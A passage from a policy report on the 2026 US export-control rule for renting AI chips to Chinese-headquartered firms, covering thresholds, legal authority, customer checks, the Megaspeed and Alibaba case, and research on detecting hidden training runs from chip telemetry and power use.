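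A foreign operator with no office or assets in the United States may not be very afraid of an American fine, but it does need more chips. The Vanguard USA reports that operators who miss the deadline face restrictions on future exports, and that the Commerce Department could respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations if countries tolerate evasion. The threat of export restrictions works as long as the best chips come from American companies.

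### An exemption for recommendations

No licence is needed for computing that a data centre provides exclusively for "commercial recommender systems". These systems choose which products an online shop displays or which video comes next, based on what users have clicked on and bought. The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business. Companies must tell BIS when they use it, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

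The exemption covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations, so a customer can't also train a chatbot on the same chips. But recommender systems can use the same hardware as chatbots and can themselves be large neural networks. The exemption depends on the provider knowing what its customer is running, and providers of raw computing power often don't know this.

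### Five countries and the Emirates

Section 744.24 applies only to someone who knows, or has reason to know, about the Chinese customer. The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of such knowledge. BIS chose these five countries because it considered the risk of diversion there too high. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the government can add more countries if the Commerce Secretary consults the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

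The rule also requires a licence for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only certain pre-approved organisations. This requirement came soon after a July 2026 announcement, listed in BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, that the Commerce Department was easing export controls for the country.

BIS can now ask about a locally owned Malaysian data centre's customers before the first chip arrives. It doesn't get that chance in Japan or Norway if the seller concludes that section 744.24 doesn't apply. American cloud companies in Malaysia don't need the country licence, because American-owned recipients are excluded, but they are still subject to section 744.24. If an American company's data centre there rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese customer, it is subject to that section on the same terms as a Malaysian competitor.

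### The control that BIS says was there all along

In the preamble, BIS also gives a new interpretation of the 2023 control in section 744.23. It now says that chips are "for an entity" headquartered in China if that company bought them, directly or through others, or if it is the exclusive or primary (more than 50 percent) remote user of the data centre's total computing. BIS insists that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to the companies that receive the chips, and advises anyone who has broken it to make a voluntary disclosure.

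The 50 percent test and the 12 million threshold can give opposite answers. Take a foreign data centre with 10,000 H100s that rents 40 percent of them to a Chinese firm. Section 744.23 does not apply on BIS's reading, because the firm uses less than half of the site. But 4,000 H100s have an aggregate TPP of 63.3 million, more than five times the threshold in section 744.24. A small site can have the reverse problem:

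| H100s at the site | Rented to a Chinese firm | Share | Aggregate TPP rented | Over 50 percent? | Over 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% | 95.0 million | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% | 63.3 million | No | Yes |
| 700 | 700 | 100% | 11.1 million | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 700 | 35% | 11.1 million | No | No |

Nvidia's reported cap of 49 percent on Chinese customers fits the 50 percent test. If the cap applies to each site's computing, as the figure suggests, it keeps Chinese customers just short of being the primary users. The cap does little to satisfy section 744.24. At the site with 10,000 H100s, 49 percent is 4,900 chips, or 77.6 million TPP. The cap alone would keep Chinese customers' share below 12 million TPP only at sites with no more than about 1,500 H100s. Nvidia has since said that it will apply the remote-access rule worldwide, so the TPP threshold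 will be the tighter limit in a large data centre.

If the 49 percent cap is older than the November rule, it may also be evidence of what the industry thought the 2023 control meant, since a company has little reason to choose 49 percent unless it believes that something happens at 50. That would support BIS's position, but most of the other evidence weakens it. The 50 percent figure appears in the 2026 preamble, three years after the control took effect. National Law Review expects BIS's position to surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia, and BIS itself had advised them for years that computing services were outside the EAR.

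The words "for an entity" can reasonably cover a front company that buys chips on behalf of a Chinese one. It is harder to stretch them to cover a data centre that owns its chips, chooses its customers and rents most of its capacity to one of them. BIS could have avoided much of the difficulty by applying the interpretation only from November 2026. As things stand, the Datasection arrangement, which supporters of the Remote Access Security Act cited as an example of something legal, might have been a violation if Tencent was using more than half of a site.

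### Chips that never left the United States

The rule has a large gap inside the United States. A chip that goes from an American supplier to a data centre in Virginia is not exported, reexported or transferred abroad. National Law Review concludes that section 744.24 does not by its terms cover computing rented from a site in the United States. A provider may therefore need a licence to rent 758 H100s in Thailand to a Chinese company, but not to rent it 10,000 in Virginia. A provider with data centres in both places could comply by moving the customer's work from Thailand to Virginia.

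Other restrictions still apply in Virginia. Americans may not support certain military and weapons uses, wherever the chips are, and sanctions bar dealings with some customers. The government can also get information from an American provider more easily than from a foreign one. If Chinese companies prefer foreign data centres for that reason, as Tan suspects, the gap may matter less in practice. But that preference formed when renting abroad was easy. A company that can no longer get 5,000 chips in Malaysia may accept American surveillance, at least for work it doesn't regard as secret.

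The Remote Access Security Act could fill this gap because it would regulate the user's access to a chip rather than the chip's shipment. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes it as letting BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items subject to the EAR. Those items include an H100 chip located in Virginia. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the bill as aimed at computing hosted in the United States, which the November rule leaves out.

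### Staying under the threshold

A Chinese company can rent up to 757 H100s from a data centre without passing 12 million TPP, if the site has no other covered customers. If it rents all 757, the site must have at least 1,514 H100s for the company to stay clear of the 50 percent test as well. Neither condition is hard to meet at a large provider.

The threshold measures capacity, so the company can use the chips for as long as it likes. At full theoretical speed, which is how Egan and Heim proposed counting, 757 H100s would reach 10²⁵ operations in about five months. At 40 percent of that speed, which is closer to what real training achieves, they would take a little over a year. That is too slow to keep up with the leading developers, but the chips are ample for adapting an existing model or running a smaller one for customers.

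The company could also rent 757 chips from each of ten unrelated providers, for a total of 7,570, and each provider would be below the threshold. Using all ten sites for a single training run would be slow and awkward, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and the links between sites are much slower than those inside a building. It might also turn the ten sites into linked data centres, although the definition seems to be written for one operator's pooled infrastructure, and it is uncertain whether a customer's own software could link sites with unrelated owners. The company wouldn't need to connect the sites if it used them for separate jobs, such as running experiments at one and serving finished models from another.

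BIS could lower the threshold, but this would bring in many more ordinary customers. It could instead make providers report customers below the threshold, so that someone could add up each customer's rentals across providers. The rule doesn't require this. Its monthly reports cover chip shipments, so a company spreading its rentals over ten providers would not appear in them as a customer.

### Whether BIS has the power

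WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most of the EAR. The Act lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, but it doesn't mention renting out the use of an item that stays where it is. WilmerHale also sees a conflict with BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act, which was apparently based on the premise that BIS needed a new law to regulate such rentals.

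The rule calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA, which takes the quotation from TechCrunch. This is a good argument for new shipments. BIS has long required licences for goods that could otherwise be exported without one when the exporter knows they will help to make weapons. Requiring a licence for chips that will serve a Chinese customer is the same kind of restriction, and a chip is undoubtedly an item.

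The argument is weaker when the chips are already abroad. BIS has to argue that the Norwegian operator transfers its own chips when it rents them to a new customer. This claim has some basis, because the EAR define a transfer as a change of use or user within a country, but the operator still holds the chips and regains their use when the contract ends. The 90-day deadline is even harder to defend on this basis. A provider that has rented the same chips to the same Chinese company since 2025 has changed neither the use nor the user, and is continuing a service that BIS used to say was outside the EAR.

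A court may never decide whether export controls reach rented computing power. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first and from the ordinary route to judicial review, so a challenger would probably have to show that BIS had acted outside the statute altogether. Companies that depend on BIS for other licences also have good reason not to sue. The legal doubt could still affect how providers behave, especially foreign ones whose lawyers tell them the American claim is weak. Some in the government seem to have had doubts too. BIS's announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing it.

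Congress could settle the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which the House approved on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate version, S. 3519, has two Republican sponsors, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democratic ones, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, according to Mondaq. The bill must pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 or be reintroduced. Some supporters say it would clarify BIS's power over remote access, which implies that BIS already has some. But WilmerHale reports that Congress has described the bill as an expansion of that power, and a provider fighting a penalty for a rental in 2024 would certainly cite that description to argue that BIS lacked the power at the time.

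The AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, began as an effort by the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, to let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales. A power to review sales would not by itself settle whether a data centre in Japan may rent to Tencent. In December 2026 Congress was still adding chip provisions to the annual defence bill. If the final text gives BIS express authority over remote access, the rule will have a much stronger legal basis from then on. Rentals between 2023 and 2026 would remain in dispute unless Congress also said what the law had been at the time.

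## Whether a provider can know who its customer is

To comply with section 744.24, a chip seller must find out who rents computing power from the data centres it supplies. Banks have checked their customers for decades, and cloud providers can borrow most of their methods. These methods work reasonably well for finding out which company signed a contract and who owns that company, but much less well for finding out whom it is acting for.

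### How a customer check works

A provider starts checking a company by comparing its registration papers with the official registry in the company's home country. The provider also confirms that the person opening the account is authorized to act for the company. A shell company can pass this stage easily because it is a real company with real papers, even though it has little business of its own.

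The provider then looks for the customer's beneficial owners and ultimate parent. Egan and Heim set the threshold for a beneficial owner at 25 percent. BIS's affiliates rule, which extended the Entity List to affiliates of listed entities in September 2025, set its threshold at 50 percent. The rule added together the direct and indirect holdings of all listed entities, according to *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (Tewarie, 2025).

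The same customer can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a listed company owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 40 percent of a cloud customer in Singapore. A second listed company owns another 10 percent of the customer. If the provider multiplies the shares along the chain, the first company's stake in the customer is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 percent, just under the 25 percent line. Under the affiliates rule, however, the holding company is restricted because a listed company owns most of it, so its whole 40 percent counts. The second company's 10 percent brings the total to 50 percent, so the restrictions apply to the customer.

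Until BIS suspended the affiliates rule, an exporter that could not work out who owned a foreign customer had to apply for a licence. Tewarie concludes that compliance required tracing the customer up to its ultimate owners.

A complete list of a company's shareholders may not show which other company controls it. A small data-centre company that depends on one customer for nearly all its revenue, or owes that customer a lot of money, will probably do what the customer wants, even if the customer owns none of its shares.

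Screening is the cheapest part of the check. Software compares the names of the company, its directors and its owners with government lists, and someone looks into any matches. The result depends on how complete the lists are. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* cites a Reuters report from June 2026 that Washington had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with China. A provider that screened those names against the Entity List would have found no matches.

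Companies also change hands, so a provider has to repeat the check or require customers to report new owners. Some customers are resellers, which rent capacity in bulk and rent it out in smaller amounts. The provider sees one account with one set of owners, and has to rely on the reseller for any information about the people using the capacity.

### The rule that Commerce proposed in 2024

The Commerce Department once planned to require American cloud companies in general to make such checks. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, called for identity checks on foreign customers to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers. President Biden's 2023 AI order, Executive Order 14110, called for reports when foreigners used American clouds to train large models. On 29 January 2024, BIS proposed a rule to carry out both orders. Gibson Dunn's *U.S.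 Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) describes the proposed rule in detail.

The rule would have covered any US person offering infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning processing, storage, networks or similar resources on which customers can run software they choose. This definition includes a small virtual server for a website as well as a cluster of AI chips. Egan and Heim had wanted identity checks only for a few very large projects, but Commerce was concerned about hackers and wanted checks for foreign customers of every size.

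Each provider would have needed a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have had to collect at least:

- the customer's name, address, email address and telephone number
- for a company, the country under whose laws it exists and its principal place of business
- the places from which the customer would use the service
- the beneficial owners of the account
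- the means and source of payment, including account numbers
- the IP addresses from which anyone used or administered the account, with the date and time

Providers could verify identity with documents, by other means, or both. Their programmes had to set out when to refuse an account, what a customer could do during checks, and when to close an account after failed checks. Providers would have kept the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and their programmes had to ensure that no third party received them.

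Commerce would generally have had to audit a provider or review particular transactions to learn who its ordinary customers were. Once a year each provider would have certified its programme, describing how it verified customers, learned of new owners and identified foreigners training large models. It would also have listed its foreign resellers and stated how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify. These certifications would have shown Commerce which providers had weak checks.

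Foreign resellers would have needed their own identification programmes. The American provider would have had to be able to give Commerce a reseller's programme within 10 days of a request. If it received evidence that a reseller had no programme, or had made no good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, it would have had to end the account within 30 days unless the reseller fixed the problem. The definition of a reseller covered foreign companies that opened accounts in order to rent capacity to someone else. It was less clear what would happen if that customer then rented it out again.

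Providers would have kept customers' names themselves, with the main exception of foreign training runs. A provider would have had to report any transaction with a foreign person that it knew resulted, or could result, in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. "Knowledge" had the same broad meaning as in the EAR. The report would have been due within 15 days and would have included the customer's identity, source of payment and cybersecurity practices, the place from which the request came, the estimated number of operations and the type of chip. A reseller would have had 15 days to report to its provider, which would have had to file with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. BIS left the technical definition of a large model for later.

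If Commerce found that a foreign person or country was using American clouds for cyberattacks, it could have restricted their accounts for up to a year at a time. It could also have exempted providers from the identification programme if they ran a strong enough programme against abuse. The big cloud companies, with their large security teams, would have been well placed to qualify. If they had, Commerce might have had the least identity information about customers of the companies best equipped to train large models, though the exemption as Gibson Dunn describe it did not cover the training reports.

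Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024, and Gibson Dunn expected a final rule within months. The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the instruction to collect training reports. The revocation did not affect Trump's own 2021 order, so Commerce could still have required the identity checks alone. It seems not to have, since the CNAS fellow who wrote about Shenzhen University found no binding rule of this kind in spring 2026.

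### What a chip seller must now ask

BIS returned to the subject in November 2026, this time relying on chip sellers to find out about cloud customers. A note to section 744.24 explains how a seller can show that it did not know about a data centre's Chinese customers. The seller "will be expected to obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data centre's own customer checks, according to text quoted by National Law Review. Those checks must cover whether persons in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers.

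Suppose a dealer wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Spain and asks the operator for the results of its customer checks. If the operator provides credible records showing no Chinese customers, the dealer can ship, as long as nothing else looks suspicious. If the records show that a Beijing company will rent 1,000 of the chips, the dealer needs a licence. If the operator can't or won't answer, BIS will presume that the dealer knew of a prohibited use unless the dealer resolves the doubt before going ahead.

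This presumption is the biggest change from earlier practice. BIS previously had to show that a seller had wilfully avoided the facts, but a dealer who ships after a refusal must now explain why it had no reason for concern. A data centre that refuses to answer may also lose the sale, and will probably get the same question from the next dealer.

A data centre may have honest reasons to refuse to share its customer list. It may have promised its customers confidentiality, or be reluctant to show the list to a supplier that also rents out computing. BIS's presumption applies even then, so the dealer has to resolve the doubt another way, perhaps by having an independent auditor examine the list.

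A data centre with a Chinese customer is less likely to lose the sale if it lies well to the dealer than if it refuses to answer. A dealer who receives a false but convincing file has no reason to know about the customer and can ship without a licence. The data centre still takes a risk by lying. WilmerHale note that the licence requirement applies to anyone in possession of the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. But BIS would first have to discover the lie, and the dealer's file would mislead it.

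The ownership question is broader than the licence requirement. The requirement depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, while the note also covers partial ownership and other forms of control. National Law Review quotes BIS's explanation that companies might otherwise avoid the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". In practice, a dealer will have to collect ownership details for many customers to whom the licence requirement turns out not to apply.

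The 2026 remote-access rule covers different companies from the 2024 proposal. The proposal would have applied to American cloud providers and their foreign resellers, but not to a Singapore company renting out its own chips. The 2026 rule applies to that company, but not to an American provider's data centre in Virginia. Under the proposal, a provider would have kept files on its own customers. Under the 2026 rule, a dealer keeps evidence about another firm's customers, and BIS sees it only on request.

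The evidence also goes out of date. A dealer checks the data centre's customers at the time of sale, but the chips may run for years. According to National Law Review, the dealer must tell the buyer to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. After the sale, the operator has to monitor its own compliance, at least until it wants to buy more chips.

### From the supplier to the customer's client

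The chain often includes more than a dealer, a data centre and a customer. For example, a data centre in Thailand might rent capacity to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller then rents it to a software company in Dubai, which trains a model for a client in Shanghai. Section 744.24 can cover this arrangement too, if the seller has reason to know about it.

| Firm | What it can check for itself | What it has to take on trust |
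|---|---|---|
| Dealer | The data centre's registration, owners and address | The data centre's account of its customers |
| Data centre in Thailand | The reseller's registration, owners, payments and reserved capacity | Who rents from the reseller |
| Reseller in Singapore | The software company's registration, owners and payments | Whom the software company is working for |
| Software company in Dubai | Its contract with the client in Shanghai | What the client will do with the model |

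The dealer is three steps from the software company, the only firm in the table that certainly knows about Shanghai. At each step, a firm is likely to pass on a conclusion, such as "no restricted customers", rather than the documents behind it. If each of the three answers had a 90 percent chance of being complete and correct, the dealer would get the truth about 73 percent of the time. If someone is deliberately hiding the client, one false answer is enough to keep the dealer from finding out.

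The firms also have commercial reasons not to identify their customers. If a reseller names its customers to the data centre, the data centre could deal with them directly. The software company may have promised its client secrecy.

The ownership check in BIS's note appears to cover only the data centre's own customers. In this example, the dealer would learn who owns the Singapore reseller and might look no further, but its legal exposure extends beyond that check. If the reseller had three employees and had reserved 2,000 chips, BIS could argue that the dealer should have asked who the chips were for. WilmerHale advise that the rule requires closer attention to such distant customers, but the rule gives sellers less guidance on how to investigate them.

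Each firm could instead report its customer's identity directly to BIS, which would then combine the records. No firm would have to show its customer list to another, and a reseller's false report might conflict with a true one from the software company. Foreign resellers and their customers would need a legal duty to report, which the 2026 rule does not impose, and some of them would have little reason to comply.

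### Megaspeed and Apex

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the centre of the Nvidia investigation, dealt with a Chinese customer through a shorter chain. Megaspeed and its subsidiaries received Nvidia chips and rented computing capacity to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Some of this appears in corporate records, but much of the rest comes from unnamed sources.

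According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, Megaspeed emerged in 2023 when 7Road, a Chinese games and cloud company with state investors, created an offshore unit in Singapore. In 2024 Megaspeed reportedly committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia chips over the next year. An Arabic account of the same investigation, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, adds that the hardware went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

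The link between Apex and Alibaba is well documented. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* found in corporate records that Apex dates from July 2023 and has its registered address in a building leased by Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada. Apex is owned by Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding, a Cayman Islands company, and its ultimate parent is Alibaba Group Holding, which is also registered there. A check that recorded only where each company was registered would have found Singapore and the Cayman Islands but missed Alibaba's headquarters in China, which are what matter under BIS's rules.

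The records also connect Apex to Megaspeed. In an agreement dated 18 June 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex as security for contractual obligations. According to CNA, the Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix had pledged its entire business. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024.

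The reported prepayment is less certain. One unnamed person told reporters that Apex had paid about $4.2 billion to "Megaspeed and other companies" to rent capacity in Southeast Asia, and had received the pledges in return. Megaspeed may therefore have received only part of that sum. The same person said such prepayments were common between data-centre firms and their customers. If the account is right, Alibaba was paying for large amounts of computing before using it, and may have helped to finance the purchase of the chips.

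The US investigation began in 2024. According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement in November 2026 that Commerce had opened the investigation after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion. The New York Times reported that in September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia. Officials worried that Nvidia equipment found there still in its boxes could easily be shipped elsewhere after the inspection. They suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. They passed their concerns to Nvidia and to the authorities in Singapore and Malaysia.

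In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed and gave no reason for Nvidia's decision, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told senators about the obstructed inspections.

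Whether the no-sell decision worked is disputed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations claims that Megaspeed kept buying chips afterwards, according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. He also asked whether the ban had covered Speedmatrix and another affiliate, PT Megaspeed International, but the departments did not address the question. A group with subsidiaries in several countries could easily get around a ban on a single company name.

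On 23 November 2026 BIS added seven companies to the Entity List: Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, four subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand, and Apex. Because BIS named the subsidiaries individually, the restrictions would cover them even without the affiliates rule. BIS said the seven were acting against American security or foreign-policy interests. This is an administrative finding and does not prove that any of them smuggled chips.

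Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" because Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips". This denies smuggling but leaves open whether Apex rented restricted chips from Megaspeed. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, had complained in a letter on 15 November about reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

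Renting the chips may not have broken the law as most companies then understood it. Under BIS's new reading of the 2023 control, Nvidia's sales might have needed a licence if Apex used more than half of Megaspeed's computing, but the prepayment doesn't show how much Apex used.

### When a check would have found Alibaba

If the relevant duties had applied throughout Megaspeed's expansion, a few would have identified Alibaba well before the chips became a public issue.

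| Duty or check | Would it have led to Alibaba? | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership check on Megaspeed | No, though it might have found the link to 7Road | 2023 |
| Screening against the Entity List | No; neither Apex nor Megaspeed was listed | 23 November 2026 at the earliest |
| The 2024 proposed IaaS rule | No, because Megaspeed was a foreign company renting out its own chips | Never |
| Search of Speedmatrix's corporate filings | Yes | Soon after 18 June 2024, if the company filed promptly |
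| The 2026 check on a data centre's customers | Yes, if Megaspeed answered truthfully | The first sale after Apex signed up, probably by mid-2024 |
| Inspection of the data centre | Probably not; it would mainly show the hardware | September 2024 |
| Request for Nvidia's sales records | Not necessarily; they would show who bought the chips | May 2025 |

The 2026 duty would have been the most useful. Nvidia would have asked Megaspeed who its customers were, and a short search for Apex in Singapore's company registry would have led to Alibaba. The threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP would not have been an obstacle. At roughly $40,000 per H100, $2 billion buys 50,000 chips with an aggregate TPP of about 791 million, and Apex would have needed only about 1.5 percent of them to pass the threshold.

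Megaspeed could have left Apex off the list. But Speedmatrix had put the relationship in writing to protect Apex's money, so a supplier that compared the customer list with the corporate filings might have caught the omission. Lenders and large prepaying customers often want a formal claim on the equipment, and records of such claims can reveal a customer that is not a shareholder. BIS could ask sellers to collect these records along with the ownership information.

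Nvidia may also have already known about Alibaba. According to CNA, the Financial Times reported that Megaspeed had used its relationship with Alibaba to become an official Nvidia cloud partner. If so, someone at Nvidia presumably heard about Alibaba when Megaspeed applied. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly asked whether Nvidia knew its client and called the buyers "obviously pass-through shell companies". If Nvidia knew the customer's name all along, a duty to identify the customer would have added little. A clear duty to seek a licence or tell BIS once it knew the name would have been more useful in 2024.

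Identifying Alibaba may still not reveal the final user. Apex's immediate parent shares its name with Alibaba's cloud division, which rents computing to other companies. This makes little difference to the licence requirement, because Alibaba is Chinese whoever its clients are. But an official trying to learn who trained a particular model would need Alibaba's customer records, or some way to tell from outside what the chips were doing.

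## Whether a provider can tell what a customer is running

A provider can know who its customer is without knowing what the customer is running. It doesn't need to see a customer's code to bill accurately, and developers with valuable models want a provider that won't look. But training a large model is hard to hide, because it uses many chips for a long time and in a distinctive pattern, so a provider can rule out very large training runs with some confidence. Distinguishing a training run from other heavy computing is harder, especially if the customer disguises it.

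### What a provider can see from outside

Heim and Egan, who proposed bank-style checks on cloud customers, also sent BIS a list of signals that a provider could use to assess what customers are running without reading their data. The list, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023), starts with billing records, as those checks would. The provider also usually knows how it has connected the chips. In 2023, a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips generally had to negotiate for them, and providers often designed large clusters for a single customer. The provider can also measure network traffic, power and storage.

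| Signal | Large-scale training | Serving a finished model | What can look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved | Thousands, joined by fast links into one cluster | Possibly more in total, but in small groups that can sit in different places | One big cluster that the customer uses for both |
| Pattern of use | Steady for weeks, with irregular interruptions | Often lower at night, when users are asleep | Bulk processing of documents, which can run all night |
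| Traffic between chips | Heavy and regular across the whole cluster | Mostly within small groups | Large scientific simulations |
| Traffic in and out | Little after the data has arrived | A constant flow to many internet addresses | Bulk processing, which has few outside users |
| Power | Rises and falls across the cluster, often about once a second | Varies with the requests | Other work that repeats in a cycle |
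| Storage | A large dataset, and copies of the weights at intervals | The weights, and little else | Simulations that save their progress |

The power signal comes from the way chips share a training job. Each chip works on its own portion of the data, then exchanges results with the others before the next step, so the power use of thousands of chips rises and falls together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports earlier findings from cloud data centres that these synchronised peaks left only about 3 percent of power capacity spare during training, compared with about 21 percent during inference, the running of finished models.

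Numerical precision is a poor test for telling training from inference, because training doesn't always need more precise numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers. It considers changes to the weights in a chip's memory a more promising sign, because training keeps updating the weights and inference doesn't. A provider would need access to the memory to look for those changes, and most customers would refuse it.

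Heim and Egan were confident that providers would notice any run above 10²⁶ operations, if only because fewer than a dozen organisations trained at that scale. Seven months later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed how to classify workloads reliably from this sort of data as an open question. These positions are compatible because a provider will almost certainly notice a customer that rents tens of thousands of chips, but may well misjudge what they are for.

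### What a reservation can rule out

The number of operations in a job depends on four things:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the job achieves. At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 performs 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 3.1 × 10²¹, operations in 90 days.

| H100s reserved for 90 days | Operations at 40% utilisation | Operations at full speed |
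|---|---|---|
| 758 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 6,500 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 32,500 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

The US remote-access rule starts to apply at 758 H100s. President Biden's 2023 order asked for reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take 758 H100s more than ten years at 40 percent utilisation. Even at full speed, and with 8-bit numbers to double the rate, they would perform only about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A provider that rents out 758 H100s for 90 days can therefore be sure, from the invoice alone, that the customer isn't training a model above the 10²⁶ threshold on those chips.

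The invoice is less informative about a customer with 32,500 H100s. In three months, that customer could complete a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, train twenty smaller models, or just answer questions from the public. But Heim and Egan estimated that a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. Few customers have budgets like that, so a provider can ask each of them what the cluster is for. Asking is the best reply to the complaint that providers can't see their customers' code, although it assumes that the customer answers honestly or that the provider can check.

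### Experiments in telling training from inference

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran the broadest test so far. They collected nine readings once a second that Nvidia chips already produce, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. None of the readings contains the customer's code or data. They made 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included training, inference, scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The researchers then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on labelled examples and tested it on other runs.

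The program classified 98.2 percent of the test samples correctly as training or something else. It wrongly labelled 3.06 percent of the other work as training, which is a problem for a provider with many customers. Suppose 10 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are secret training runs. The program would flag nearly all of the 10, along with about 306 innocent jobs. But if the provider first used its reservation records to exclude every job with fewer than 5,000 chips, and 50 jobs remained, it would expect only one or two false alarms. The error rate comes from samples of about 30 seconds, so a provider could probably reduce it by waiting for repeated flags.

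Rahman and Tajdari also tried to defeat their own classifier. Over five rounds, they disguised training in 20 general ways, such as slowing it down or mixing it with inference, and retrained the classifier after each round. It usually did badly against a new disguise and then caught it every time once it had trained on examples. The hardest disguises to detect came from an attacker who had studied how the classifier worked. The classifier detected 43 to 87 percent of these when it had trained on other disguises but not the one being tested. It detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several chips, because communication between the chips gave additional clues. Those tests used at most eight chips, so they only suggest that a run on thousands would be hard to hide.

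All these results assume that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari thought this reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who doesn't control the underlying system. But some customers rent whole machines and install their own operating system, and a company that owns its data centre controls the whole system. Either could send the monitor false readings or replay old ones from permitted work. The researchers propose having the chip protect and sign its own readings so that software can't alter them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) similarly argues for evidence that can be shown to come from the chips under inspection.

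A provider or inspector can also measure the chip's power use from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and everything else with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly during weight updates, which draw less power than its other steps.

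The researchers then recorded training disguised in four ways. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time without having been trained on examples of them. The fourth mixed small updates to a few of the model's parameters into a lot of inference, and detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent, although a separate check for the dip in power raised it to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. A customer can't tamper with the probe through software, but somebody has to install and guard each one, and a cluster of 32,500 chips would need a great many probes.

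One meter for a whole building would be much cheaper, and would suit a colocation operator. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of training in a building's total power use. Their method, which follows the rhythm as it speeds up or slows down, detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When they averaged over a full second, detection fell to 32 percent, so a billing meter would not work.

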